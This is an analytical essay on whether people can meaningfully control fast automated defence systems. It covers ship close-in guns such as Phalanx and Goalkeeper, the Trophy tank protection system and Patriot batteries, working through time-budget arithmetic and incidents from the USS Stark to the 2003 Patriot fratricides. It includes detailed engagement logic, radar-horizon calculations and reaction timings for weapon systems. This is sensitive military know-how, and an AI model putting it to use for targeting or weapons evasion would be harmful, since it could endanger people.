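# Decision speed in automated defence systems and whether people can meaningfully intervene

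## The speed argument, its main reply and the terms they use

Automated defence systems, once switched on, detect and respond to attacks with little or no human action. The best-known examples shoot down missiles, aircraft and drones. Related software blocks intrusions into computer networks or warns of a nuclear launch. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air defence systems, Bode and Watts (2021) cite an estimate that 89 states operate air defences, and link the growth of automation in these defences to the speed of the attacker. Naval gunners in the Second World War still tracked enemy aircraft by hand, using a gunsight that corrected for the distance the aircraft would travel before the shell arrived. Supersonic aircraft and guided missiles then left less time to react, and militaries gave computers more and more of the work between detection and firing.

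What people can still do in the seconds between warning and impact is a matter of dispute. Those who want more automation reason roughly as follows:

1. The threat reaches its target within seconds of detection.
2. A person needs longer than that to understand the situation and decide what to do.
3. A defence that waits for the person will therefore fail.
4. So the machine must make the decision to fire.

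Thomas K. Adams made an early version of this speed argument in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (2001), where he expected weapons to become too fast and too numerous for people to direct. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, made the argument in March 2026 and gave the example of a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves 90 seconds for a response, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*.

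The premise about arrival times can be tested by measurement, and the answer differs from weapon to weapon. How long a person needs depends on what they have to decide. Confirming that an object falling at several times the speed of sound is a missile takes less thought than working out whether a descending aircraft is an airliner. The argument also assumes, often without its supporters saying so, that the machine's mistakes will do less harm than the attacks a slower defence would let through.

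### Two replies

The usual reply is that AI mostly helps people decide. On this view, the software provides decision support by sorting, ranking or recommending, and a person keeps the formal decision. *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?* (Herr, 2015) gave an early version of this reply, arguing that reports of human obsolescence in war were exaggerated. Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy secretary of defense, gave an official version in November 2023, saying that AI could speed up and improve commanders' decisions while a human remained responsible for every use of force.

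Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, quote Hicks but disagree with her. They lay out the reasoning behind her position as follows. People and machines each have decision-making abilities that the other lacks, so together they have more abilities than either alone, and therefore they will perform better. Hill and Gerras think better performance doesn't always follow, because a pair can have all the abilities of its members and still do worse if one slows the other down. They argue that people faced with more decisions than they can handle will start to approve recommendations in bundles, defer to the software without checking it, or loosen its settings without permission. Deferring to the software in this way is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

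Their best evidence comes from Gaza, where an Israeli intelligence officer who used a target-selection system called Lavender recalled spending 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing but a stamp of approval. This supports the claim about deference, but it is weaker support for the claim about speed because the officer was not responding to an incoming missile. A 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief cites reports that operators were under extreme pressure to strike quickly, but an army can reduce that kind of pressure.

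The same piece makes a simpler point against decision support. Software can cut the time needed to gather and sort information almost to nothing, but if a person takes the final step, the whole process still takes at least as long as that person does. This is true, but it matters only if the person takes longer than the attack allows.

A different reply is that human judgement remains even though nobody can deliberate in the last few seconds, because people can decide in advance. They choose what the system may shoot at, where and for how long, and the machine then applies their decision. The British Ministry of Defence came close to this view in a 2011 doctrine note, quoted in Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013). The ministry thought some autonomous operation was already feasible where targets are easy to distinguish and the surroundings uncluttered. The Cipher Brief's contributor holds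 a current version of this view, that the real decision belongs to the developers, testers, commanders and policymakers who settle what the system may do.

That contributor also accepts the speed argument for some kinds of attack. The two views are consistent because the speed argument concerns who decides during the attack. Someone who accepts it can still think that a person made the decision that counts a day or a year earlier.

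### How an engagement runs

An engagement is one use of a weapon against one target, from detection to interception or abort. It has six stages: detect, track, identify, decide, fire and assess. A search radar detects an object. The command computer then opens a track, a running record of the object's position, speed and presumed identity, and predicts the object's path. To identify the object, the computer compares the track with the zones where its operators allow it to fire and with stored flight paths for airliners and friendly aircraft. Some systems also send an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically.

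Then a person or the computer must decide whether the track is a threat and whether the rules of engagement (the standing orders on when to use force) permit a shot. If several tracks qualify, the computer ranks them. The launcher fires an interceptor, which flies towards the target, and the crew or the computer checks whether it hit.

Most air defence systems can run the decision stage in two ways. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes both for Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, which Hawley studied for more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist. In semi-automatic mode, the system recommends a shot but fires only if a person authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires at tracks that meet its criteria unless a person stops it. The two modes can use the same radar, computer and missile, and differ in what happens if the operator does nothing.

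The loop terms describe the same difference from the operator's side:

- In the loop: a person must approve each engagement.
- On the loop: a person supervises the system and can stop it.
- Out of the loop: no person can intervene once the system is active.

Writers draw the line between in-the-loop and on-the-loop control in slightly different places. Hawley treats Patriot's semi-automatic mode as in-the-loop control. Bode and Watts, who adapt a five-level scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, place a system on the loop even when it needs human approval, if the computer rather than the person picked the target. They argue that approval under severe time pressure amounts to a brief chance to veto. They are right about the pressure, but if an operator freezes, a system that needs approval will not fire, while one that the operator can only veto will.

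### The time budget

How much room a person has depends on a subtraction:

time budget = time from detection to the last useful intercept − computing time − interceptor flight time

The last useful intercept is the latest moment at which a hit still protects the target. After that, the incoming weapon is so close that its wreckage may do the damage anyway. Computing time covers everything the machine must do before a person can decide, and everything it must do after the decision in order to launch.

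Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 20 kilometres away, flying straight at the ship at 500 metres per second. The crew must hit it at least 5 kilometres out. The missile takes 30 seconds to cover the 15 kilometres in between. The computer takes 5 seconds, and an interceptor averaging 1,000 metres per second takes another 5 to reach the 5-kilometre mark. That leaves 20 seconds for a person. The table varies the missile's speed and the detection range and keeps everything else the same.

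| Missile speed | Detection range | Detection to last useful intercept | Computing and interceptor flight | Time budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m/s | 20 km | 30 s | 10 s | 20 s |
| 1,000 m/s | 20 km | 15 s | 10 s | 5 s |
| 1,000 m/s | 40 km | 35 s | 10 s | 25 s |
| 1,000 m/s | 12 km | 7 s | 10 s | −3 s |

Doubling the missile's speed halves the time to the last useful intercept but cuts the time left for people by three quarters, because the computer and the interceptor take as long as before. Detecting the faster missile at twice the distance more than makes up for the loss. The attacker's speed alone therefore does not determine how much time people have. Navies and armies can give them more time with better or more distant sensors, quicker computers and faster interceptors, though these cost money.

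If the operator needs 10 seconds to decide, the ship can wait for that decision when the budget is 20 or 25 seconds, but only the automatic mode will work when it is 5 seconds. When the budget is negative, removing the person doesn't help, because the machine would also fire too late. The speed argument therefore applies only when the budget is above zero but shorter than the time a person needs. Anyone who claims that an attack is too fast for people has to show that its budget falls within that range.

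Facing several threats at once, like facing faster ones, leaves less time for each decision. If four missiles arrive together and one operator has 20 seconds to judge them in turn, each decision gets 5 seconds. A saturation attack involves more simultaneous threats than the defenders can handle one by one. Operators who insist on approving every shot, or who supervise too closely, could be overwhelmed in such an attack. Hawley, who is sceptical of much automation in Patriot, accepts that a high degree of it is needed against a large salvo of ballistic missiles. Hawley also holds that even a single ballistic missile engagement is too complex and too short for direct human participation.

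### When people decide

The time budget covers only the decision before launch. People also make decisions about an engagement at other moments, and much of the disagreement over speed comes from considering only one moment.

Before the attack, commanders and crews choose the firing mode, the area in which the system may fire, the types of target and the hours of operation. Designers have already narrowed these choices through the criteria they wrote into the software. People have plenty of time to make these decisions but little information, because nobody yet knows which aircraft will be in the sky.

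During the attack, an operator can approve or veto a shot and, on some systems such as Patriot, abort a missile in flight. The formula leaves out the time that an abort adds. With a budget of 5 seconds and an interceptor flight of 5 seconds, the crew has up to 10 seconds to prevent a mistaken hit. The extra time is useful mainly if new information arrives in that time, such as a late radio call from a friendly pilot.

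After an engagement, people can stop the system before it fires again, change its settings and review what happened. These steps come too late for whatever the interceptor hit, but they can still save the next aircraft if somebody notices the error before another track meets the same criteria.

### Meaningful human control

The long argument over the phrase "meaningful human control" is about whether any of these decisions is enough to make the use of force a human act. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, coined the phrase in its 2013 paper because it wanted to give some content to British ministers' promise to Parliament that weapons would always operate under human control. The 2011 doctrine note, however, described a drone that fires on the basis of its own sensors as potentially "entirely legal".

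Meaningful human control, in its basic sense, requires that people have enough understanding, time and power over a use of force for it to count as theirs. Article 36 set out three requirements. The operator and those who plan the attack need adequate information about the target area, the likely effects and why the system proposed a particular object as a target. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) added that control requires more than pressing a button when prompted by a computer.

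All this applies to each individual attack, and the 2013 paper says that setting a mission's parameters is not sufficient. Read strictly, that rules out automatic mode. Yet the paper does not condemn the ship-mounted anti-missile systems it mentions. It reports the case for their lawfulness, which rests on the operator understanding the sensors and controlling where and for how long the systems run, and it criticises British doctrine for setting no limits on area or duration. It also allows that one attack may include several targets. Whether a captain meets the requirement therefore depends largely on how attacks are counted. A captain who switches the system on at the start of a ten-minute missile raid has taken a positive action if the whole raid is one attack, but has taken one action for perhaps forty attacks if each incoming missile counts separately.

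States disagree about "meaningful human control" partly because they apply the phrase to different things. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, observed that people had begun to use it without Article 36's reference to individual attacks, so that it could mean control over a weapon system, over its critical functions (selecting and engaging targets), or over each attack. A state can meet one of these definitions and fail another with the same weapon.

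The definition of meaningful human control also matters because it would determine which weapons a proposed ban covers. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) defines fully autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without such control. Governments with automatic defences in service therefore have an interest in what the term means. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that seeks the ban, judged in 2020 that two of the best-known systems, Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx ship gun, seemed to be permitted. Its reasons were that they work within tight limits, aim at munitions rather than people and allow a human override. Bode and Watts think this judgement is too generous, because an override is of little use if the operator lacks the time or knowledge to tell when to use it.

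The United States prefers another phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", which appears in the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons. This wording is looser because "appropriate" lets the amount of human involvement vary with the weapon and the situation, and because judgement, unlike control, need not come from the person at the console during the attack. A commander who sends a ship into a combat zone with its guns in automatic mode has clearly exercised judgement, but it is much harder to say whether that commander controls what the guns do twenty minutes later.

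## Automatic guns that defend ships against missiles

Many warships carry a gun that, once the crew has switched it on, can find, track and shoot at an incoming missile without further help. Navies call it a close-in weapon system because it is the last defence against missiles that have got past the ship's longer-range interceptors and decoys. The speed argument is most likely to be right for these guns, because an anti-ship missile flies just above the waves, so the ship's radar detects it late, and the gun can hit it only in the last kilometre or two.

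Navies became much more worried about anti-ship missiles in 1967, when Egyptian boats used them to sink the Israeli destroyer Eilat. The United States developed Phalanx, a six-barrelled 20 mm cannon on a swivelling mount with its own radars, and first put it on a ship in 1980. The Dutch developed Goalkeeper, a heavier 30 mm equivalent, at about the same time. Bode and Watts cite an estimate that more than 45 states operate some 2,000 close-in systems, which makes these guns the most common kind of automated air defence.

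### How the gun works through an engagement

A search radar on top of the Phalanx mount measures the bearing, distance, speed, heading and height of each object around the ship. The gun's computer then applies three tests:

1. The object must be coming closer. The computer discards anything that is moving away.
2. It must be able to hit the ship. If it is not heading straight for the ship, the computer works out from its speed and heading whether it could still turn in time.
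3. Its speed must lie between a minimum and a maximum.

These tests check only how an object moves. Goalkeeper also uses an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but Phalanx does not. A friendly aircraft that flies towards the ship at the right speed therefore passes the same Phalanx tests as a missile.

When an object passes, the mount turns to face it. Once the object is about 8 km away, a second radar with a narrower, more precise beam takes over the tracking. At about 2 km, the gun either opens fire or recommends firing to the operator, depending on the mode. It fires 75 rounds a second, which empties its 1,550-round magazine in about 20 seconds. The radar tracks both the bullets and the target, and the computer measures the gap between them and adjusts the aim until the gap closes. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) calls this a closed-loop system.

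Finally, the computer assesses whether the target has been destroyed and, if so, stops firing. NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx* lists ceasing fire among the functions that the single mounting performs itself. This step can fail because wreckage may still move like a threat. During an exercise in October 1989, the Phalanx on the USS El Paso hit a target drone, then fired at it again as it fell towards the sea. The second burst struck the bridge of another American ship, the Iwo Jima, and killed an officer.

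The U.S. Navy's fact sheet *MK 15* (2021) describes Phalanx as the only close-in system in service that carries out every step from search to kill assessment by itself. That seems too strong, since Goalkeeper also handles everything from detection to destruction without help and then moves on to the next most urgent target.

### What the crew decides

The crew can set the gun to automatic mode, semi-automatic mode (which the US Navy calls manual mode), or standby, in which it will not shoot. They can also adjust the minimum and maximum speeds, within limits the designers set. The captain's steering affects what the gun can target, because Phalanx can swing only 150 degrees to either side and the ship's structure can block its view.

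An operator can order "hold fire", a manual override that breaks off an engagement or prevents one from starting. If the operator takes one second to react to the first shot, the gun has already fired 75 rounds, and nobody can abort them in flight the way a Patriot crew can abort a missile. The override is therefore useful mainly before the gun opens fire, when the operator already knows that something friendly is in the way.

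### The arithmetic of a sea-skimming missile

The curve of the Earth hides a low-flying missile until it is quite close. From a height *h*, the line of sight touches the horizon at a distance of √(2*Rh*), where *R* is the Earth's radius. Radar waves bend slightly downwards in the atmosphere, and engineers allow for this by pretending that the Earth is a third larger than it is. With the heights in metres and the distance in kilometres, the sum of the two lines of sight, one from the radar and one from the missile, comes to:

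radar horizon ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

For a radar 20 metres above the sea and a missile flying at 5 metres, that gives 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 km. The table shows how long a missile takes to reach the ship from that distance and from the distance at which the gun takes each step. The slower missile flies at just under the speed of sound, and the faster one at more than twice that speed.

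| Missile's distance from the ship | Time left at 300 m/s | Time left at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 28 km (radar horizon) | 92 s | 31 s |
| 8 km (tracking radar takes over) | 27 s | 9 s |
| 2 km (gun fires or recommends fire) | 6.7 s | 2.2 s |
| 1.5 km (gun's effective reach) | 5 s | 1.7 s |

The operator has less time than the last two rows show, because the gun must hit the missile while it is still some distance from the ship. In February 1983 the frigate Antrim shot a target drone at close range, and the wreckage bounced off the sea into the ship, started a fire and killed a civilian instructor.

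Suppose the bullets must hit the missile at least 500 metres from the ship, they take half a second to get there, and the gun needs one second of firing to bring the burst onto the target. The slower missile takes 5 seconds to fly from the 2 km mark to the 500-metre mark, which leaves an operator in manual mode 3.5 seconds to react. An alert operator who has nothing to do but press a button might manage that. The faster missile leaves only 0.2 seconds, which is too short for any person, though the gun could still respond in time in automatic mode.

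Goalkeeper's figures are similar. It reportedly takes 5.5 seconds from automatically detecting a missile flying at twice the speed of sound to destroying it. It opens fire when the missile is 1,500 metres away and should destroy it by the time it is 300 metres away. The missile covers that distance in less than two seconds.

The speed argument is correct about the shot, but much weaker about the decision to put the gun in automatic mode, which the crew can make while the missile is still on its way from the horizon, or earlier if they have some other warning. A taller mast adds little warning time, because raising the radar from 20 to 40 metres extends the horizon by less than 8 km. A radar aircraft at 9,000 metres has a horizon of about 400 km for the same missile. It may not detect so small an object at that distance, but it can often detect the aircraft that is about to launch one.

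### USS Stark, 1987

The crew of the American frigate Stark had that kind of warning. On the evening of 17 May 1987, while the ship was patrolling the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi fighter hit it with two Exocet missiles, killing 37 sailors. The investigation report, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released with large parts blacked out, gives an almost minute-by-minute account.

At about 8.15 pm the captain, who knew that an Iraqi jet was flying south, told the officer in charge of the operations room to watch it closely. The sailor who operated the Phalanx left for the toilet at 8.50 without telling that officer. At 9.03 a radar operator asked to send the jet a standard warning, and the officer replied, "No, wait". The jet turned towards the ship at 9.05, about 60 km away, and nobody in the room noticed. It launched its first missile at about 9.07 and its second a minute later.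 The Phalanx was in standby throughout, and both missiles struck at about 9.09.

The captain, Glenn Brindel, gave a different account a few days after the attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. He said the crew normally kept the gun in manual mode and were switching it to automatic when the first missile hit. They had only a few seconds to act, he said, because nobody knew of the missile until a lookout saw it. The investigation is the better evidence on the gun's mode because it drew on sworn testimony and radio recordings. The two accounts differ on the time available because they start from different moments. The crew had seconds from the lookout's alarm, about two minutes from the launch and about four minutes from the jet's turn.

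The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* argues that when the jet turned, the officer should have put the Phalanx in automatic mode, locked the fire-control radar onto the jet and changed course. Three days earlier, an Iraqi jet had approached another American ship, the Coontz. The Coontz's crew challenged the pilot by radio, turned the ship so that its weapons could bear and loaded a missile onto the launcher, and the jet never turned towards the ship.

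Automatic mode alone might not have saved the Stark. The missiles came in close to the edge of the arc that the gun could cover, and the ship held its course. The gun had also been failing one of its tests intermittently, and the crew had not fired it since March. Still, according to anonymous sources in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*, investigators had no evidence that the gun would have failed to fire in automatic mode. The newspaper's *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reported the Navy investigators' conclusion that the combat system could have defended the ship if the crew had used it properly.

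The setting that mattered was standby, which officers had plenty of time to change. But Brindel explained that they had reason to be cautious, because in automatic mode the gun might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. The Naval Institute reports that a similar concern about false alarms led the operator of the ship's missile-warning receiver to turn off its audible alarm, which the operator thought went off too easily.

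### USS Jarrett and USS Missouri, 1991

An accident in the Gulf War showed that Brindel's worry about automatic mode was reasonable. On 25 February 1991 the battleship Missouri was shelling Iraqi positions in Kuwait with several smaller ships around it. Before dawn, Iraqi forces fired two Silkworm anti-ship missiles. One fell into the sea and a British destroyer, HMS Gloucester, shot down the other. The Missouri's crew had switched its four Phalanx guns from standby to automatic, but the guns did not fire.

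The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places the accident that afternoon, although other accounts place it during the morning attack. The crew of another British ship saw smoke on the shore and warned that a missile was probably on its way. The smoke came from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up. The Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of metal strips that misleads a missile's radar, which came down between the battleship and the frigate Jarrett. The Jarrett's Phalanx, already in automatic mode, locked onto the chaff and fired. Some of the rounds hit the Missouri, causing only superficial damage and no injuries.

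The accident happened mainly because the gun was in automatic mode with a friendly ship in the line of fire. A faster human reaction might have cut the burst short, but it would have been better for the Jarrett's crew to block fire in the Missouri's direction beforehand or return the gun to manual mode. The accident also shows that the gun endangers a larger area than it defends. Its effective reach is about 1.5 km, but its bullets can travel about 5.5 km, so the area in which they might hit somebody is about 13 times as large as the area in which they can reliably hit a missile.

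### The Yūgiri, 1996

On 4 June 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific, the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri used its Phalanx to shoot down an American A-6 Intruder that was towing a target for it. The two aviators ejected and the destroyer's crew picked them up. A Japanese navy official first suggested a mechanical fault, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996). But Japan's Defence Agency later found that the gunnery officer had given the order to fire before making contact with the aircraft to confirm its position, and that the captain had failed to notice the mistake, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996).

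The cable was long enough to make the accident avoidable. The Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173*, which relies on unofficial sources, gives the aircraft's speed as 340 knots and the target's distance behind it as 5.5 to 6 km. At that speed, the target passed any given point more than 30 seconds after the aircraft did. Nobody was under attack, so waiting half a minute to fire would have done no harm. The requirement for a human order did not protect the aircrew because the officer who gave the order was wrong about where they were.

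Newer versions of Phalanx give operators a better way to check a target. According to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, they carry infrared and video cameras aligned with the barrels, which let an operator see what the gun is aiming at. The operator needs time to look, and has that time during an exercise.

### USS Gravely, 2024

On 30 January 2024, Houthi forces in Yemen fired an anti-ship cruise missile towards the Red Sea. It came within a mile of the American destroyer Gravely before the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down. Nobody was hurt. It was the first time a Phalanx had shot down a Houthi missile.

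A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers a mile in a little over five seconds. In any firing mode, the crew had to have the gun switched on, manned and pointing at a clear arc before the missile got that close. This readiness was the difference between the Gravely and the Stark. The Gravely is also the only one of the four cases in which the last few seconds mattered much.

### Why this is an easy case

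Conditions at sea suit an automatic gun unusually well. The gun defends one ship and hits targets only within a small area around it. Civilians are rarely inside that area, although merchant ships and fishing boats do pass through the waters where navies fight. A missile has nobody on board, so shooting one down by mistake wastes little more than ammunition if the bullets hit nothing else. Few harmless objects fly a few metres above the waves, straight at a warship, at close to the speed of sound. Aegis warships have shot down aircraft in error with longer-range missiles, but those aircraft were much harder to tell apart from threats.

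Bode and Watts argue that operators have meaningful control only if they understand how the system picks targets, understand the situation around them and can scrutinise the system's choice at the moment of use. A Phalanx operator can meet the first two conditions before an attack but not the third, at least against a fast missile. If an object really is skimming the sea towards the ship, there is little to scrutinise. Scrutiny would be valuable when the system is tracking something else, such as a cloud of chaff or a friendly aircraft. In the Jarrett and Yūgiri cases, the useful information was the location of friendly forces, which the crews could have obtained before anyone fired.

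These advantages depend on the setting and the target as much as on the gun. The current version of Phalanx can also engage small boats, helicopters and drones. A speedboat doing 40 knots takes more than 70 seconds to cross the gun's effective range, so the crew has time to look at it through the camera and decide whether to fire. The boat also has people aboard and may be a fishing boat. The case for automatic fire at missiles therefore does not support automatic fire at boats.

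The gun loses other advantages when it is moved ashore. In 2005 the US Army began deploying a trailer-mounted version in Iraq to shoot down rockets and mortar shells aimed at its bases. A spokesman for the manufacturer later credited it with defeating 105 attacks, most of them by mortar. Naval rounds that miss fall into the sea, but around Baghdad they would have come down on houses. The Army therefore used ammunition that destroys itself if it misses, a safeguard the engineers chose long before any attack.

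Systems that protect tanks have even less time. Trophy, which Israel fits to its Merkava tanks and the United States to some of its Abrams tanks, uses radar panels to detect incoming rockets and missiles and fires a burst of metal fragments to destroy them just before they hit. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 metres away, averaging 200 metres per second, arrives in half a second. People need about a quarter of a second to press a button when an expected light comes on, so a crew could not identify the grenade, make a decision and still leave Trophy time to act. An anti-tank missile fired from 2 km at the same speed takes 10 seconds, which is long enough for the crew to react if they notice the launch, but they cannot know in advance which weapon is coming. Trophy therefore has to work automatically, and it does not fire at projectiles that will miss the tank. It affects a far smaller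 area than a ship's gun, but soldiers often walk beside tanks, and the fragments or the exploding warhead can hit them. Commanders have to decide beforehand how close their infantry may come while the system is on.

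## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003

Patriot operates in much busier airspace than a ship's gun. It defends airfields, cities and troops against aircraft and missiles, and its interceptors can travel tens of kilometres through areas where friendly aircraft also fly. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard. Armed forces call mistaken attacks on their own or allied forces fratricide. Both times the crews believed a missile was about to arrive, so the accidents are a good test of whether lack of time was the real problem.

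### Where the automatic mode came from

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. For each object the radar tracks, the computer works out whether it is likely to hit something the battery protects (Military Times, *Patriot air defense interception is costly*, 2026). The older PAC-2 interceptor explodes close to its target. The newer PAC-3 finds the target with its own seeker in the last moments of flight and rams it.

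Hawley worked on studies of Patriot from the late 1970s until the Army began using it in January 1984. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot did only a little more for its operators than its predecessor, Hawk. The automatic mode was a much bigger change. An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that its firing logic came from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard's computer ran most of the battle once a person had given the go-ahead.

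Automatic engagement made sense for Safeguard. It would have intercepted the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where no friendly aircraft fly and a mistaken shot would have mattered far less than a missed warhead. A ballistic missile is also fairly easy to recognise, because once its engine stops it follows a predictable arc at great speed. Patriot works lower down, where aircraft dive, turn and change speed, and where most of them may be friendly. Hawley's early studies supported the view that the automatic logic was too "brittle" to use against aircraft, meaning that it handled clear cases but not unusual or ambiguous ones. The Army initially instructed crews not to use automatic mode, which Patriot had only because the logic was available from Safeguard and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies.

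Hawley's main objection to the design is that automatic mode is close to all or nothing, with few "decision leverage points" where operators can influence an engagement while the computer is running it. A leverage point might make the computer wait for a second radar to confirm a doubtful track before firing at it. Without these points, the crew can only let the process run or stop it, and to stop it in time they must already know that something is wrong.

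Upgrades that began in 1988 gave Patriot a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched to automatic mode to fire at Iraqi Scuds. There were stories of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no crew hit one, and the Army left the war very confident in the automatic mode. In 1992 Hawley wrote an unpublished paper that warned against relying on it. The Army later shortened training and staffed the control stations with less experienced soldiers.

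### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

The Patriot crews in Iraq were there to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense. But they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a British board of inquiry. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. Shortly before 2.48 am local time, the pilot began to descend. The descent matched the Patriot computer's profile for an anti-radiation missile, and a symbol on the battery crew's screen showed one coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no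 reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and the interceptor hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet, killing the pilot and the navigator instantly.

Other accounts of the timing differ. The Cove, an Australian Army forum, puts three minutes between the computer's classification of the Tornado and its destruction. That interval includes the interceptor's flight and perhaps some time before the crew began to consider firing. A 2004 press report in the AI Incident Database places the aircraft about 16 miles from the battery, or one minute's flying time. That implies a speed of 960 mph, well above the speed of sound and improbable for an aircraft coming in to land. The one-minute estimate is more consistent with the missile the crew thought they saw than with the Tornado.

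Several things had to go wrong for the crew to make this mistake. The programmers had based the computer's criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world, so the criteria were very broad. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. The planners of the return routes had not accounted for the positions of the Patriot batteries, so an aircraft that followed the published height and speed procedures could still look like a missile.

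The Tornado's IFF equipment had also failed. Ground staff had checked the encrypted form, Mode 4, before the engines started and found it working, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The crew did not know about the fault, so they could not follow the procedures for flying home without IFF.

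The battery could also have queried the aircraft with Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes. The board counted this as a contributory factor. But if the power failure disabled the Tornado's whole IFF set, the aircraft would not have answered a Mode 1 query either.

The board also listed "autonomous" operation as a factor, meaning that the battery had no direct link to its battalion headquarters, not that it was in automatic mode. The crew had to reach headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery because their communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. They could not see the wider air traffic picture, and the board thought that seeing it would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that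 the American investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules in "perceived self-defense".

### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a "second look" before Patriot fired again. They left the system in automatic mode but told the batteries to put their launchers on standby, so the computer could not launch anything until somebody made a launcher ready. Relations between pilots and Patriot crews were already tense. Two days after the Tornado's loss, an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot battery, thinking its radar had targeted the aircraft. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

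On the night of 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk after a mission. Space Daily gives the time of the loss as about 11.30 pm. Hawley's account and The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), which reports the official summary, together give this sequence:

1. A Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to its command centre, and the centre's staff recorded the track as a missile.
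2. Seconds later, another battery, closer to the front, reported a missile too. Its crew judged that the missile was heading for them and the troops they were protecting.
3. Each report made the others seem more credible, and the operators at all three sites grew more confident.
4. The tactical director at the command centre gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready."
5. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired.

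The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, radioed that he had seen two missiles launch and tried to evade them. They destroyed his aircraft less than 10 seconds later, according to NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*.

Accounts differ on what the director ordered. The Washington Post reported that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley writes that the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The passage of the official summary quoted by NBC News Clone fits Hawley's version better, because it describes the centre ordering the battery to "launch status" and criticises how the centre did so.

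The official summary says the crews mistook the F/A-18 for a missile, but Hawley thinks nothing was there and attributes the track to electromagnetic interference between radars. On his account, the PAC-3 interceptor flew to where the missile should have been, searched for it with its own seeker and found White's aircraft. Hawley's explanation is more convincing because he took part in the Army's later study of the accidents, and the official summary did not explain how anyone could confuse a jet with a much faster missile. If he is right, working IFF might not have helped White, because the crews would have been querying a missile that did not exist. The agreement between the two batteries was also weaker evidence than it seemed if the same interference had affected both radars.

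The standby arrangement kept the main danger of automatic mode but lost much of its speed. Someone had to give an order before any launch, which took time, as approval does in semi-automatic mode. But the order concerned only the launchers, so the director could give it without deciding that the track was hostile.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missiles in flight. Hawley thinks the board was judging in hindsight. The director would have had to notice the unexpected launch, realise that the track was false and order the abort, all within the missiles' short flight. Central Command, which ran the war, eventually decided against disciplinary action.

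The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then forbade them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Engagements with short-range ballistic missiles are often over too quickly to get permission, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the rule was never tested against one.

### Two fratricides in 11 engagements

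Hawley counts two fratricides among 11 ballistic missile engagements, or 18 per cent. The total matches the nine Iraqi missiles counted by the Defense Science Board plus the two aircraft, although the crew that shot down the Tornado mistook it for an anti-radiation missile, not a ballistic one. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened areas Patriot was protecting, and the board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. Crews did not engage another six missiles because of where they were going to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

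Eleven engagements are too few to give a reliable error rate. If every engagement carried the same independent risk of fratricide, two cases in 11 would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2 to 52 per cent for that risk. Even that range is unreliable, because commanders changed the operating rules between the two accidents and so may have changed the risk.

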